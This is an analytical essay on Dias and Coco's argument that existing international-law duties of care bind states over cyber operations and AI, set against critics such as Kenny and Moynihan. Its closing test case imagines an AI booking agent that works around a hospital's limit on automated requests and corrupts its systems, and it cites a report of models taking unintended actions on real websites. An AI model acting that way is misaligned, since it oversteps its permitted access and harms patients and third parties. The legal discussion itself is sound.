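# Talita Dias and Antonio Coco on cyber due diligence in international law

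## Why states' duties over cyber operations were in dispute by 2021

Cyber due diligence is the idea that a state must take reasonable care to stop people from using its territory and computer networks to harm others abroad. Governments and lawyers disagree over whether international law requires this or merely encourages it. Talita Dias and Antonio Coco argued in *Cyber due diligence in international law*, a 2021 report of some 200 pages, that several older legal duties already require it, whatever those duties are called. They made the core of this argument in a journal article, *Cyber Due Diligence* (2021), where Dias's name appears as de Souza Dias.

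### The attribution problem

The dispute arose from a practical difficulty in that a cyber operation can do serious harm before anyone knows who is behind it. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) struck hospitals and laboratories in the Czech Republic and forced them to delay operations. Other intruders tried to steal the results of vaccine trials. Coco and de Souza Dias collected such incidents to illustrate the difficulty in *Cyber Due Diligence in Public Health Crises*, an essay they wrote during the pandemic.

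To hold a state to account, a victim must first find the machine and the person behind an attack. This is difficult because attackers send their traffic through virtual private networks, which make it appear to come from somewhere else, or forge the numerical address that identifies a computer on the internet. The victim must then show that the conduct legally counts as the state's own. Both steps are called attribution. What a state's officials and soldiers do on duty counts as the state's conduct. For private hackers the usual legal test is "effective control", which means roughly that the state directed the particular operation, so a government that merely tolerates hackers does not meet it. The Oxford Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict's *Cyber Due Diligence*, the web page of the project behind the two texts, gives this high threshold as one reason why official attribution is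 so hard online.

Showing which country an attack came from does not help much either. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field of Information* (2015), a consensus report, experts from 20 governments warned that an operation's origin in a state's territory "may be insufficient in itself" to attribute it to that state. They added that those who accuse states should substantiate the charge.

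Lawyers therefore began to ask instead what a state should do when attackers use its territory or networks. A state that knew of an operation and did nothing would be responsible for its own inaction, and the victim would not need to identify the attackers. The European Union took this approach in April 2020, when it called on every country to "exercise due diligence" and act against those who ran malicious operations from its territory.

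Treaties bind the states that join them, but no treaty laid down a general duty of cyber due diligence, so the argument was largely about customary international law. This unwritten law consists of what states generally do and accept as law. Lawyers call that acceptance *opinio juris*, and without it a common practice is only a habit or a courtesy.

Due diligence is an obligation of conduct, which means that a state must try with proper care but does not break the law merely by failing. An obligation of result, by contrast, requires the state to achieve a stated outcome. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), a short account by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, illustrates this with a 2001 text on hazardous activities drafted by the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts. Under that text, the state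 of origin must make its best efforts to minimise the risk of cross-border harm, but it does not guarantee that no harm will occur. Similarly, a state has met its obligation if its investigators work competently but still miss a criminal gang.

### From the *Alabama* to the Corfu Channel

The idea of due diligence is much older than computers. Britain was neutral during the American Civil War, but a shipyard on the Mersey built the *Alabama*, which raided Union merchant ships for the Confederacy. American diplomats had warned British officials, who failed to stop the ship from sailing. In 1872 arbitrators in Geneva found that Britain had not used due diligence and ordered it to compensate the United States, even though Britain had not carried out the raids itself. Coco and de Souza Dias list the case among early arbitrations over the protection of foreigners. The dispute was about the duties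 of neutrals, but the reasoning is similar.

*Island of Palmas* (1928) provided a reason for the duty. The United States and the Netherlands both claimed a small island south of the Philippines, and the arbitrator had to say what sovereignty over territory involves. He held that a state's exclusive rights there bring with them "the obligation to protect within the territory the rights of other States". Other states cannot protect those rights themselves because they may not act there. However, the arbitrator was deciding who owned the island, and he did not find that either state had neglected the duty.

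In *Trail Smelter* (1941), the duty did depend on harm. Fumes from a privately owned smelter in British Columbia had damaged land across the border in Washington State. The tribunal held Canada responsible because a state must at all times protect other states "against injurious acts by individuals from within their jurisdiction". Smelting metal is lawful, so the duty could not depend on the polluter having broken a rule of international law. Lawyers now call this duty the no-harm principle.

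*Corfu Channel* is the most important case for cyber operations. On 22 October 1946 four British warships sailed north from Corfu through a channel in Albanian waters, which the Royal Navy had swept for mines in 1944 and checked again in 1945. The destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine off the Bay of Saranda, and the destroyer *Volage* struck another while towing it. *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)*, the International Court of Justice's own summary, gives the toll as 45 dead and 42 wounded. Three weeks later British minesweepers cut 22 moored mines in the channel.

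Britain argued that Albania had laid the mines, or that two Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's connivance, or that Albania had known about them regardless of who laid them. The judges spent little time on the first claim in the International Court of Justice's *Judgment of 9 April 1949* (1949), since Albania had no navy beyond a few launches and motor boats. The second claim rested largely on the testimony of a former Yugoslav naval officer, who said he had seen men load mines onto two minesweepers shortly before the explosions. The judges required more certainty for so grave a charge and concluded that the minelayers "remain unknown", which in discussions of cyber operations would be called a failure of attribution.

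The third claim succeeded. The judges refused to presume that Albania knew of the mines just because they lay in its waters, and they left the burden of proof on Britain. But they recognised that a victim can rarely collect direct evidence inside another state's borders, so they let Britain prove Albania's knowledge by inference, as long as the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt.

The circumstantial evidence was strong. Albania watched the strait so closely that its guns had fired towards British cruisers that May. The minelayers would have needed at least two hours and passed about 500 metres from the shore. When the court's naval experts ran a test on a moonless night, observers at one of the look-out posts clearly saw and heard a blacked-out motor ship go by. Albania's later conduct was also evidence against it, because its government protested when Britain swept the minefield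 but never protested about the mines.

Since Albania knew about the minefield, it had to notify shipping in general and warn the British squadron as it approached, but it did neither. The judges accepted that the minelayers might have come as late as the night before, which would have left little or no time for a general notice. But a look-out post reported the warships at about one in the afternoon, and the coastal authorities could still have warned them. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible by eleven votes to five, observing that "nothing was attempted" to prevent the disaster. The ruling rested partly on every state's obligation not to knowingly let others use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States". Dias and Coco call this the *Corfu Channel* principle.

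UNIDIR draws two conditions from the judgment: the state knew of the potential harm, and it had a real chance to prevent or reduce it by reasonable action. Both are harder to establish for a cyber operation. The judges could infer knowledge from hills, look-out posts and the time it takes to moor a row of mines. Malicious traffic, however, crosses a country's networks in a fraction of a second, mixed in with enormous volumes of ordinary traffic.

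### A voluntary norm and a binding rule

By 2021 two texts had restated this old duty for computers, and they gave opposite answers about its force.

The first text was the 2015 UN report. Its experts came from governments that agree on little else in this field, including China, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the General Assembly endorsed their work by consensus. Paragraph 13 recommends eleven "voluntary, non-binding norms", the third of which, 13(c), covers the use of a state's territory. The second text was the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), edited by Michael Schmitt, in which a group of legal experts set out how they thought international law applies to cyber operations. The manual itself is not binding, but its experts agreed that a general duty of this kind already existed in customary law and applied online, and they stated it as Rule 6.

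| | *Corfu Channel* judgment (1949) | United Nations norm 13(c) (2015) | *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, Rule 6 (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | An obligation of every state | Voluntary: states "should not" | Binding custom, in the experts' view: a state "must" |
| What the state guards against | "acts contrary to the rights of other States" | "internationally wrongful acts using ICTs" (information and communications technologies) | Cyber operations that touch other states' rights and also have "serious adverse consequences" for those states |
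| Knowledge | "knowingly" | "knowingly" | Only in the commentary to the rule |
| Where | The state's territory | The state's territory | Its territory, and any territory or cyber infrastructure under its governmental control |

Norm 13(c) differs from a due diligence duty in the harms it covers, as well as in using "should" rather than "must". An internationally wrongful act is, strictly, a breach of international law attributable to a state. Read literally, norm 13(c) would therefore not cover a ransomware gang working for itself, and a victim would again have to attribute the operation to a state, which due diligence was supposed to make unnecessary. Another passage of the United Nations report suggests that its drafters had private groups in mind as well. Paragraph 28(e), in the chapter on how international law applies, provides that states "must not use proxies" to commit wrongful acts,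 but it uses weaker language where due diligence would apply, providing only that states "should seek to ensure" that non-state actors do not use their territory to commit such acts.

Rule 6 does not use the term "internationally wrongful acts", but it applies only if the consequences are serious, a condition missing from both *Corfu Channel* and the UN norm. Of the three, only Rule 6 uses the phrase "due diligence".

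Given these conflicting texts, the debate came to focus on whether states had accepted a binding rule called cyber due diligence. If they had not, they had made only voluntary promises, and the law had a gap. On this view, the UN experts' use of the word "voluntary" was evidence against any duty, since governments would hardly recommend as optional something the law already required. By mid-2021, Argentina, Israel, New Zealand and the United Kingdom had denied or doubted that such a binding rule existed, and most states had taken no public position.

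Dias and Coco call this an "all-or-nothing" debate. They argue that both sides overlooked the possibility that a state might owe duties under older rules that never mention computers, even if no special cyber rule exists. They attribute part of the problem to the term "due diligence", which lawyers use for a general principle of law, for one or more separate obligations, and for a standard of conduct, the meaning Dias and Coco choose. Two people can therefore disagree about whether "due diligence" applies online without disagreeing about what a state has to do. Dias and Coco instead ask how far international law requires states to protect other states and individuals from harm by cyber operations.

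### How the report and the article came about

Both texts came out of a project at the Oxford Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict. Dias was then a junior research fellow in law at Jesus College, Oxford, and a research fellow of the institute. Coco was a lecturer at the University of Essex and a visiting fellow. Dapo Akande, an Oxford professor of international law who co-founded the institute, led the project and supervised their research.

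Akande was also a co-convenor of the Oxford Process on International Law Protections in Cyberspace, through which international lawyers publish joint statements of what they think the law already requires. The first, in May 2020, concerned cyber operations against health care. More than 130 scholars and practitioners agreed in it that states already have obligations to prevent such operations from their territory. Statements on vaccine research and on elections followed that year. Dias and Coco cite all three. The signatories signed in a personal capacity, so the statements record lawyers' views and are not the state practice that forms customary law. They also came from Dias and Coco's own institute, which limits their value as independent support.

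The Government of Japan paid for the research. Both texts carry the usual notice that the views are not necessarily the sponsor's, but Tomohiro Mikanagi of the Japanese foreign ministry helped to bring the project about and commented on drafts of the article. He also sat on the panel at the report's online launch on 19 October 2021, according to the Oxford Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict's *Cyber Due Diligence Report Launch Event* (2021). Readers may want to keep this connection in mind where Dias and Coco rely on Japan's official statements, as they do when they argue that the UN norms do not change binding law.

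The core of the report is the fourth of its five chapters, where Dias and Coco identify four sets of existing duties that require states to take care online. Much of that chapter reappears word for word in the article, while chapters 2, 3 and 5 contain mostly material that the article does not. Chapter 2 classifies harms by whether an operation damages software, hardware, data or people. Chapter 3 covers sovereignty and jurisdiction, because Dias and Coco reason that a state's duty of care extends as far as its power to make and enforce law. Chapter 5 surveys the laws, policies and views of fourteen states, including Japan, China, Brazil, Iran and South Africa, for measures that a careful government could adopt.

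Chapter 1, which the article condenses into a few pages, discusses whether rules that states made for land, sea and air apply to computer networks without new proof that states meant them to. The rest of the work depends on how this question is answered.

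## The argument that existing duties already bind states online, and how it was received

Dias and Coco answer that the older rules do apply to computer networks, and that nobody needs to prove it afresh. Their reasoning comes down to four premises:

1. Due diligence is a standard of conduct, a measure of how much care a state must take. It is not itself a rule.
2. Several binding rules of international law contain that standard.
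3. General international law covers every kind of state activity, whatever the technology, unless the rule in question has a narrower scope or a special rule makes an exception.
4. States have made no such exception for computer networks, and a voluntary norm does not cancel a binding rule with similar content.

If all four claims are true, states already owe duties of care online. The main critics accept that due diligence is a standard but dispute much of the rest of the argument.

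### Standard, rule or principle

Coco and de Souza Dias argue that due diligence is a standard because many unrelated rules use it. They find it in duties to prevent genocide, to curb marine pollution, to keep deep-sea mining from harming people and the environment, and to cooperate against transnational crime. The care a state must take differs from one duty to the next, which would be strange if they all applied a single rule. They compare due diligence to reasonable care in domestic law, where carelessness has legal consequences only if someone owed a duty of care.

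Most of these duties involve three parties: the state that owes the duty, the source of the harm (a hacker, a company, another state or even a natural event) and the potential victim. Coco and de Souza Dias call them "protective obligations" because the state has to protect the victim from the source.

The Dutch foreign minister took a different view in a 2019 letter to parliament, calling due diligence "an obligation in its own right" while admitting that not all countries agreed. But the minister based the obligation on the *Corfu Channel* judgment, so the Dutch government would expect much the same as Dias and Coco of a state whose territory hackers were using. Whether due diligence is an obligation or a standard matters more where no underlying rule covers the harm, because a standard needs such a rule in order to apply and a free-standing obligation does not.

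Others treat due diligence as a general principle that applies throughout international law. Joanna Kulesza argued for this in a 2016 monograph, and the *Tallinn Manual* experts wrote in similar terms. Kenny (2023), a research fellow at the British Institute of International and Comparative Law, gives the most detailed rebuttal. Kenny shows that the International Court of Justice first identifies a rule that binds the state and only then asks how much care the rule requires. In the Bosnian genocide case of 2007, for example, the judges observed that the duty to prevent "varies from one instrument to another".

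Due diligence could also belong to the law of state responsibility, which determines when a state must answer for a breach and what it then owes. If fault were a general condition of responsibility, a careful state would have a defence against almost any claim. Kenny quotes James Crawford, who rejected that general condition in a commentary on the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility. Crawford wrote that some rules demand due diligence and others impose strict liability, and that the standard can be determined only from the rule itself.

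Kenny, the severest critic of Dias and Coco, therefore agrees with them on this premise. Moynihan (2023) does too, arguing in *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* that due diligence needs a "hook" in an existing rule. The article drew on a Chatham House discussion among officials, academics, companies and civil society. The International Law Commission may eventually settle the matter. It added due diligence to its programme of work in 2025 and appointed a special rapporteur, but its topics usually take several years to produce an agreed text.

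Dias and Coco base their argument on four kinds of existing duty. Two are unwritten duties that they regard as binding on all states: the *Corfu Channel* principle and the no-harm principle. The other two, the duty to protect human rights and the duties of care in the law of armed conflict, rest largely on treaties. In *Corfu Channel*, the judges listed the territorial duty among "certain general and well-recognized principles". For the no-harm principle, Dias and Coco rely on the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on hazardous activities, which they say reflect state practice well beyond environmental law.

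### Old rules and new technology

Dias and Coco conclude that lawyers must look for a limit on a rule's scope in the rule itself and may not assume one. Some rules of international law do have a limited scope. The freedom of navigation that states must respect on the high seas does not extend to another country's territorial waters, and the customary duty to assess environmental impact covers only activities that may physically harm the environment. Other rules are not limited in this way, such as the ban on arresting another country's serving head of state, which applies wherever and however the arrest happens. Dias and Coco find no limit in *Corfu Channel* or in *Island of Palmas*, where the arbitrator referred to protecting other states' rights without specifying what they should be protected from.

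Dias and Coco also have a fallback reply to lawyers who hold that applying an old custom in a new setting means identifying a new one, which needs its own state practice and *opinio juris*. They argue that one can often deduce the specific rule from the general one, and that the deduction creates a strong presumption and reduces the practice required. On one reading, the *Corfu Channel* judges reasoned this way when they moved from a general duty over territory to a particular duty to warn ships about mines.

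The usual objection to applying existing duties online is that cyberspace is a separate domain, like the sea or outer space, and needs its own rules. Dias and Coco respond partly by tracing the history of the word "cyberspace". An architect and an artist used it in the 1960s for physical installations. William Gibson gave it its digital meaning in his science fiction of the 1980s and later called it "evocative and essentially meaningless". In the 1990s, activists used it to argue that governments had no authority over the internet. According to Dias and Coco, the word refers to a set of tools: cables, satellites, circuits and code, along with the people who use them. When hackers hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds software, companies and government agencies around the world had to pay for the damage.

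Dias and Coco's best authority for the claim that the law is neutral between technologies is the International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. The judges held that humanitarian law applied to these weapons, even though they accepted that the weapons differed in kind from all earlier ones and that states had made most of the relevant law before the weapons existed. However, the judges relied on the "intrinsically humanitarian character" of those rules, so the opinion is weaker support for extending a duty to police one's territory.

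Roy Schondorf, then Israel's deputy attorney general, set out the opposing view in December 2020. He said that lawyers cannot automatically presume that a customary rule from the physical domains applies to the cyber domain. They should ask whether the practice behind the rule is closely related to the cyber activity, and whether states accepted the rule only for a particular domain. He contrasted environmental law, where a government typically controls or oversees a polluting power plant, with cyberspace, which is mostly private and decentralised. He added that national computer emergency teams do help one another, but voluntarily.

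Schondorf's test is closer to Dias and Coco's than the tone of the dispute suggests, since both involve looking for limits in the rule's own history. They disagree about what to conclude when that history shows no limits.

### Voluntary norms and what states have said

Dias and Coco's last premise concerns norm 13(c), the voluntary UN norm on the use of a state's territory. They argue that a recommendation can repeat a binding rule without weakening it. For example, under another norm in the same 2015 UN report, states should guarantee full respect for human rights online. The report includes human rights in the law that already applies to states' use of information and communications technologies. In 2021 all UN members agreed, in the final report of an open-ended working group, that norms "do not replace or alter States' obligations or rights under international law".

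That sentence preserves whatever obligations states already have, but it does not show that a duty of care is one of them. This premise therefore depends on the claim that binding rules already exist.

Kenny takes the UN record as proof of the opposite, that states do not consider themselves bound. Government experts again listed due diligence among the voluntary norms in 2021, and the open-ended working group moved its language on due diligence from the agreed text to a chair's summary. But eight of the 25 countries whose experts agreed the 2021 norm, including France, Germany and Japan, are on Kenny's own list of states whose statements lend support to a binding duty. The record shows disagreement among states rather than a collective rejection of such a duty.

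The table compares the states that each side named.

| | Named by Dias and Coco in their two 2021 texts | Named by Kenny or Moynihan in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Support some form of duty | Australia, Austria, Chile, Czech Republic, Denmark, Dominican Republic, Ecuador, Estonia, Finland, France, Guatemala, Guyana, Iceland, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, Peru, South Korea, Sweden | More than 25 by Moynihan's count; names missing from the 2021 lists include Costa Rica, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Poland, Romania and Switzerland |
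| Deny or doubt it | Argentina, Israel, New Zealand, United Kingdom | The same four and the United States |
| Undecided | Most states had not taken a position | Canada wanted further study; Singapore asked for more clarity |

Coco and de Souza Dias write that the supporting statements "overshadow" the four against. They do outnumber them, but they vary in strength. Finland said it was clear that states "have an obligation". Australia spoke of "corresponding responsibilities", and its expert told the UN group that there was no international consensus on whether the duty was a legal one. In 2020 the European Union called on countries to act "consistent with international law", but Kenny points out that it did not say the law requires them to act. Guatemala is on the list of supporters, although it had also warned that the novelty of cyberspace might rule out some international obligations.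 The critics also find states hard to classify. Moynihan counts Poland among the states that accept a binding duty, while Kenny puts it with those that use non-mandatory language.

The sceptical states also differ from one another. New Zealand said it was not yet convinced that a "cyber-specific" obligation had emerged, and the United Kingdom likewise doubted a specific customary rule. Both statements are compatible with Dias and Coco's argument, which does not depend on a cyber-specific rule. The United States went further in 2021, saying it had not identified the practice and *opinio juris* to support due diligence as a general obligation under international law. That position is harder to reconcile with a binding *Corfu Channel* principle.

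Kenny described the supporters in 2023 as mostly European. This became less true in January 2024, when the African Union adopted a common position that treats due diligence online as an obligation. The UN's second open-ended working group finished in July 2025 with a consensus report that did not settle whether it is one.

### Who has to prove what

Dias and Coco disagree with Kenny about what the silence of most states means. For Dias and Coco, a general rule extends to new technology by default, so silence leaves it in force. Anyone who wants to exclude computer networks must show that states have excluded them through general practice that they accept as law. Kenny holds that every extension needs its own practice and *opinio juris*, so silence means that the duty does not extend to computer networks. Kenny therefore concludes that claims of a binding duty are *lex ferenda*, the law as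 its advocates would like it to be.

Kenny addresses the default argument with mixed success. Kenny replies that UN reports recognise the "unique attributes" of these technologies and allow for additional norms. But the possibility of new norms does not show that existing ones don't apply, and the same reports affirm that international law applies. Kenny also objects that the default bypasses state consent. Dias and Coco could answer that states consented when they accepted the general rule, just as a state that accepts the ban on the use of force need not consent again for each new weapon.

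Dias and Coco claim only that particular rules apply wherever each rule's conditions are met, so part of Kenny's criticism does not apply to them. He describes the argument as a claim that due diligence is a "universal standalone source" of obligations in every area of activity. Kenny regards the difference between the two claims as superficial, and says that states either have binding due diligence obligations over cyber operations or they do not. On Dias and Coco's patchwork view, however, a state could owe a duty to protect human rights online but no duty over some other kind of harm.

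A better objection is that states have deliberately left some areas to soft law, meaning standards without binding force. For example, only soft law covers a government's failure to prevent a banking collapse, even though that failure may do enormous damage abroad. If general duties of care already covered every activity, it is unclear why states would have left such gaps, or spent years negotiating binding rules on business and human rights. The *Corfu Channel* principle can withstand this objection, because a bank failure need not infringe any right of another state. The no-harm principle is more vulnerable because it also covers lawful activities. It also has limited support in state practice, since Moynihan found that of the states treating cyber due diligence as binding, only Costa Rica and Norway referred to transboundary harm.

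Kenny mostly argues, though, that there is no general rule to extend. He says that Albania's duty in *Corfu Channel* came from innocent passage, the right of foreign ships to sail peacefully through a state's waters, and that the no-harm principle belongs to environmental law. His evidence for the first claim is weaker than it looks. The judges listed "every State's obligation" over its territory separately from the freedom of maritime communication. Kenny also presents a sentence about the case by the legal scholar Sarah Heathcote as the court's conclusion. Heathcote argued that a state owes due diligence only in relation to established rights. This limits the *Corfu Channel* principle but does not refute it, because the judges' wording already refers to other states' rights. It does mean that a victim must first identify a right that the cyber operation infringed.

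Moynihan raises a more serious problem with the judgment. Albania had conceded the general duty in its written pleadings, so neither side argued the point and the judges did not explain where the duty came from. In the Bosnian genocide case, the court also declined to say whether states have a general obligation to prevent others from breaking international law. Kenny and Moynihan both treat that passage as a warning against generalising. But the court left the question open, so the passage is not a ruling against Dias and Coco.

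Kenny also cites state practice. He knows of no case in which a state acted against a cyber operation because it believed due diligence legally required it to. This would weaken the case for the duty if it needed its own state practice, but it matters less if existing duties apply online by default. He also points out that the United States, the United Kingdom and others openly run cyber operations against systems abroad, and that France and the Netherlands do so while endorsing the duty. Those operations have little bearing on the *Corfu Channel* principle, which concerns other people's use of a state's territory.

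Moynihan first asks whether a general rule exists, and reasons that without one, states have no duty online unless a cyber-specific rule emerges. That seems the right order. Kenny gives no convincing reason why a truly general rule would need new proof for each technology, but he and Moynihan give reasons to doubt that the two unwritten duties are as general as Dias and Coco suppose. The other duties in the patchwork are less vulnerable to criticism. Kenny's main objection to the law of armed conflict is that most cyber operations happen outside war. Moynihan accepts that human rights law requires states to take reasonable protective measures, and denies only that this proves a general rule.

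### Agreement and influence

Many governments now share Dias and Coco's conclusion, but this is weak evidence that the two influenced them. Estonia, France and the Netherlands stated their positions in 2019, and Finland in 2020, before either text appeared. Most states that accept a binding duty cite *Corfu Channel*, as Moynihan notes, and any foreign ministry could have found that judgment on its own or in the *Tallinn Manual*.

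The argument's influence would be clearer if a government adopted its distinctive part, the combination of several separate duties. Kenny writes that Costa Rica and Ireland "appear to have been influenced" by such arguments when they published positions in July 2023 that also cited due diligence in human rights law and the law of armed conflict. He offers no evidence beyond the resemblance.

Among scholars, Kenny explicitly rejects the patchwork argument. He says that splitting a general principle into smaller ones leaves each with even less authority. He calls this kind of scholarship "interventionism", by which he means that scholars try to stretch the law to cover gaps they find dangerous. He speculates that such concerns may have been behind some states' 2022 veto, which kept the Oxford institute out of the UN working group. Moynihan discusses Dias and Coco's case for a duty to prevent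 cross-border harm but is not persuaded that the duty covers cyber operations. She recommends that governments not let the legal dispute delay practical work on stronger standards.

Kenny concedes that the growing number of supportive statements may be the early stages of a new customary rule. If so, states could come to have a binding duty of cyber due diligence even if Dias and Coco were wrong that one existed in 2021.

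## Applying the same duties to artificial intelligence

In *‘Handle with Care’*, a chapter of a handbook on warfare and artificial intelligence (AI), Coco and Dias (2024) set out the duties of care that they believe states already have regarding AI. According to a note on the manuscript, they wrote it in July 2021, three months before they launched their report on cyber operations, although a few footnotes are later additions.

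Coco and Dias argue, as they do for cyber operations, that existing duties of care cover new technology by default. They have firmer support for weapons than they had for cyber operations. In 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts especially harmful arms, agreed that international law governs lethal autonomous weapons. Support for extending the duties to civilian AI is weaker, because the government statements on due diligence that they cite, from Finland, France and the Netherlands, are about information and communications technologies.

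Coco and Dias apply all four kinds of duty to artificial intelligence: the *Corfu Channel* principle, the no-harm principle, the duty to protect human rights and the duties of care in the law of armed conflict. Coco and Dias add that the law of armed conflict requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to review whether international law would prohibit its use. They also stress the duty to ensure that others respect that law. This duty applies in peacetime too, so it covers a state that only sells an AI system that someone else may later use in a war.

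### Harm without an attacker

Most of the risks that Coco and Dias describe come from how machine-learning systems work. These systems find statistical patterns in past data, so they repeat the biases in that data and can fail in situations it did not cover. Face-recognition software from several large companies made more mistakes with women and non-white people. A self-driving car may mistake lines of de-icing salt for lane markings, an error a human driver could easily avoid. Engineers often cannot explain why a system reached a decision, and the people who supervise it tend to defer to it, which is known as automation bias. On the battlefield, a commander may know in general what triggers an autonomous weapon without knowing which vehicle or person will trigger it.

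The cyber texts mostly concerned hackers who meant to do harm. An AI product may do harm while its owner is using it lawfully, which makes it harder to say what a state should have known. Under the *Corfu Channel* principle, a state answers only for acts it knew or should have known about. Coco and Dias argue that AI's failures outside its training data are well documented, so a state should expect harm when it permits AI to be used in situations its training data did not cover. In their example, state A lets its companies use facial recognition on ethnic groups in state B that the software was not trained to recognise.

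In Dias and Coco's view, the no-harm principle has a lower threshold. The existence of a risk is enough to trigger the duty, and a state must keep up with the science that reveals such risks. They go furthest on human rights, arguing that a government cannot use AI's unpredictability as an excuse, because knowing that AI is unpredictable already puts it on notice.

This reasoning is open to challenge. The *Corfu Channel* judges required proof that Albania knew about one particular minefield, whereas knowing that AI systems sometimes fail is much less specific. If such general knowledge were enough, the knowledge requirement would rarely protect a state. The facial-recognition example is more convincing because it concerns a specific system with a known gap.

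### What states should do from design to use

Coco and Dias want states to take care throughout an AI system's life, whether they build it, buy it, sell it or let others use it.

| Stage | Measures that Coco and Dias propose |
|---|---|
| Before development or purchase | Pass laws on which uses are lawful; review new weapons, ideally through a standing body of lawyers and technical experts |
| Design and training | Check where the training data came from and whether it is biased; build in ways for people to override the system |
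| Before deployment | Test accuracy and behaviour in unexpected conditions; check that people can explain the system's decisions; decide whether it should make decisions or only inform them |
| In use | Train the operators; keep effective human oversight; switch the system off if a safety feature degrades; repeat the review of weapons that keep learning |
| After harm | Investigate, hold those responsible to account and give victims a remedy |

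Dias and Coco present these measures as ways to fulfil the duties, so a state could also comply by other means. They consider human oversight unnecessary for harmless uses and note that it can take away the speed that made the system worth having. They also say that oversight is "nothing more than a charade" if the supervisor lacks expert knowledge or real independence.

Coco and Dias's advice on systems whose decisions nobody can explain has aged less well. They say that states should avoid machine learning in such cases and perhaps return to older rule-based programs, which programmers can check. But today's leading AI models are all machine-learning systems that even their designers only partly understand, so the advice, taken literally, would rule out most of the AI that governments and companies now use.

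Coco and Dias also want impartial experts to carry out the reviews, because a few large companies dominate the technology. They point to the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which recommended spending at least eight billion dollars a year on military AI research. By their count, 12 of its 15 members were current or former senior technology company executives. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) records that no state has yet publicly reviewed an AI cyber weapon.

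### Dias's work on AI agents

Dias has since made AI policy her main work. According to *Talita Dias*, a profile by the British defence think tank RUSI, she led research on international law and new technologies at Chatham House before moving to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include technology companies. She is now its international policy and government lead.

In September 2025, Dias wrote a policy brief at Partnership on AI, *AI Agents & Global Governance*. AI agents are programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, and some of them can operate other software or write and run code. The brief considers how far international law, non-binding norms and accountability bodies can deal with the harm agents might do across borders and to human rights. Dias leaves out military uses, so the brief does not cover the law of armed conflict.

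A companion article in Just Security, *Governing AI Agents Globally*, gives the legal reasoning. States may not use agents to undermine another state's sovereignty or interfere coercively in its affairs. International law also "arguably" requires states to take care when they let others develop and deploy agents in their territory. This duty would cover harm to foreign governments, companies and individuals, whether the agents malfunctioned or were misused. The UN's voluntary cyber norms apply too, on the reasoning that an agent acting online is part of the same technological environment.

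Human rights treaties require states to respect people's rights and protect them from violations by others. Dias sees privacy as a key concern, since an AI agent may need access to a person's emails, files and calendar to do its job. Companies have no direct obligations under these treaties, but the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights ask them to look for and prevent harm to human rights.

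The duty to protect, the idea that the law applies whatever the technology, and the pairing of binding rules with voluntary norms all come from the 2021 argument. The treatment of malfunctioning agents and the attention to companies and accountability bodies are new, as is the claim that international law protects the agents that governments and companies use for public services such as health care. In the earlier chapter, Dias and Coco wrote that states "are liable" for AI uses in their territory that cause significant harm abroad. Dias is more cautious in the Just Security article, which presents the duty as only arguable. The summary of her brief is firmer and lists preventing cross-border harm among the things that governments must do.

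Dias finds serious gaps in accountability. A state that breaks international law must stop and repair the damage, and an injured state can go to an international court, take countermeasures or turn to the UN Security Council. But no central body enforces the rules, and rivalry often prevents the Council from acting. Partnership on AI also identifies unclear liability and conflicting national laws as problems.

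The Just Security article also gives two reasons why agents make accountability harder. The first, that their actions "are not directly attributable to a state", is too broad. As *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* explains, if a state's own armed forces field an autonomous system, the system's conduct is attributable to the state. Attribution is difficult mainly when a private company runs the agent, which is also when a duty of care would be most useful. The second reason is that states usually answer only for foreseeable harm, and agents may behave unpredictably. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier chapter, where unpredictability itself put states on notice.

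Dias recommends testing agents before and after release, detecting their failures, limiting what they can do and keeping people in charge of high-stakes decisions. She also wants critical infrastructure to have backups, which potential victims could arrange for themselves. She proposes a UN special rapporteur on AI and human rights, and wants the UN's new scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance to take up the subject.

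### A test case: the disrupted hospital

Suppose a company in state A runs an agent that books medical appointments for its customers. Nobody tells it to do harm, but it works around a limit on automated requests at a public hospital in state B and corrupts the booking system. The hospital loses two days of appointments, and some patients miss urgent treatment. Such a case is no longer far-fetched. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies.

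State A did not direct the company, so B can complain only about A's own lack of care. If B tells A what is happening and A does nothing, B has a good argument under the *Corfu Channel* principle, provided the principle applies online. In 2021, government experts at the UN agreed in a voluntary norm that a state has the necessary knowledge if it is aware of the activity or has received notice in good faith. UNIDIR adds that the norm does not require a state to monitor everything on its networks.

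It is harder to show that A should have acted before the agent reached the hospital. Earlier incidents with the same agent would help, as would proof that A knew the company had never tested it on hospital systems. Marques, a doctoral researcher at Leeds Beckett University, argued in March 2026 that harm is foreseeable when a state deploys AI cyber tools without adequate testing, safeguards or supervision. But he was writing about a state's own operations, whereas A has only allowed a company to operate.

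A test based only on what A knew would also reward ignorance. A government that required companies to report incidents would learn of more dangers and so take on more responsibility, while one that did not ask could claim ignorance. The "should have known" standard is meant to prevent this, but lawyers have not settled how much it requires. Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence*, asked his colleagues on the International Law Commission for "a more robust analysis" of the test. He observed that technological capability raises the threshold of what a state should know.

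Even if A had the required knowledge, the *Corfu Channel* principle covers only acts "contrary to the rights of other States". Coco and Dias say that the act need not be internationally wrongful and that private actors can commit it. It therefore seems possible to treat the company's use of the agent as the act, and to look at its effect on B rather than at anyone's intentions. B must still identify which of its rights was infringed. It would struggle to show coercive interference, because the agent's actions were not aimed at making B's government do anything. B could more plausibly claim interference with a public health service, though this would be less persuasive if the hospital were private. The patients' right to health belongs to them as individuals, so harm to them does not by itself show that A allowed an infringement of B's rights.

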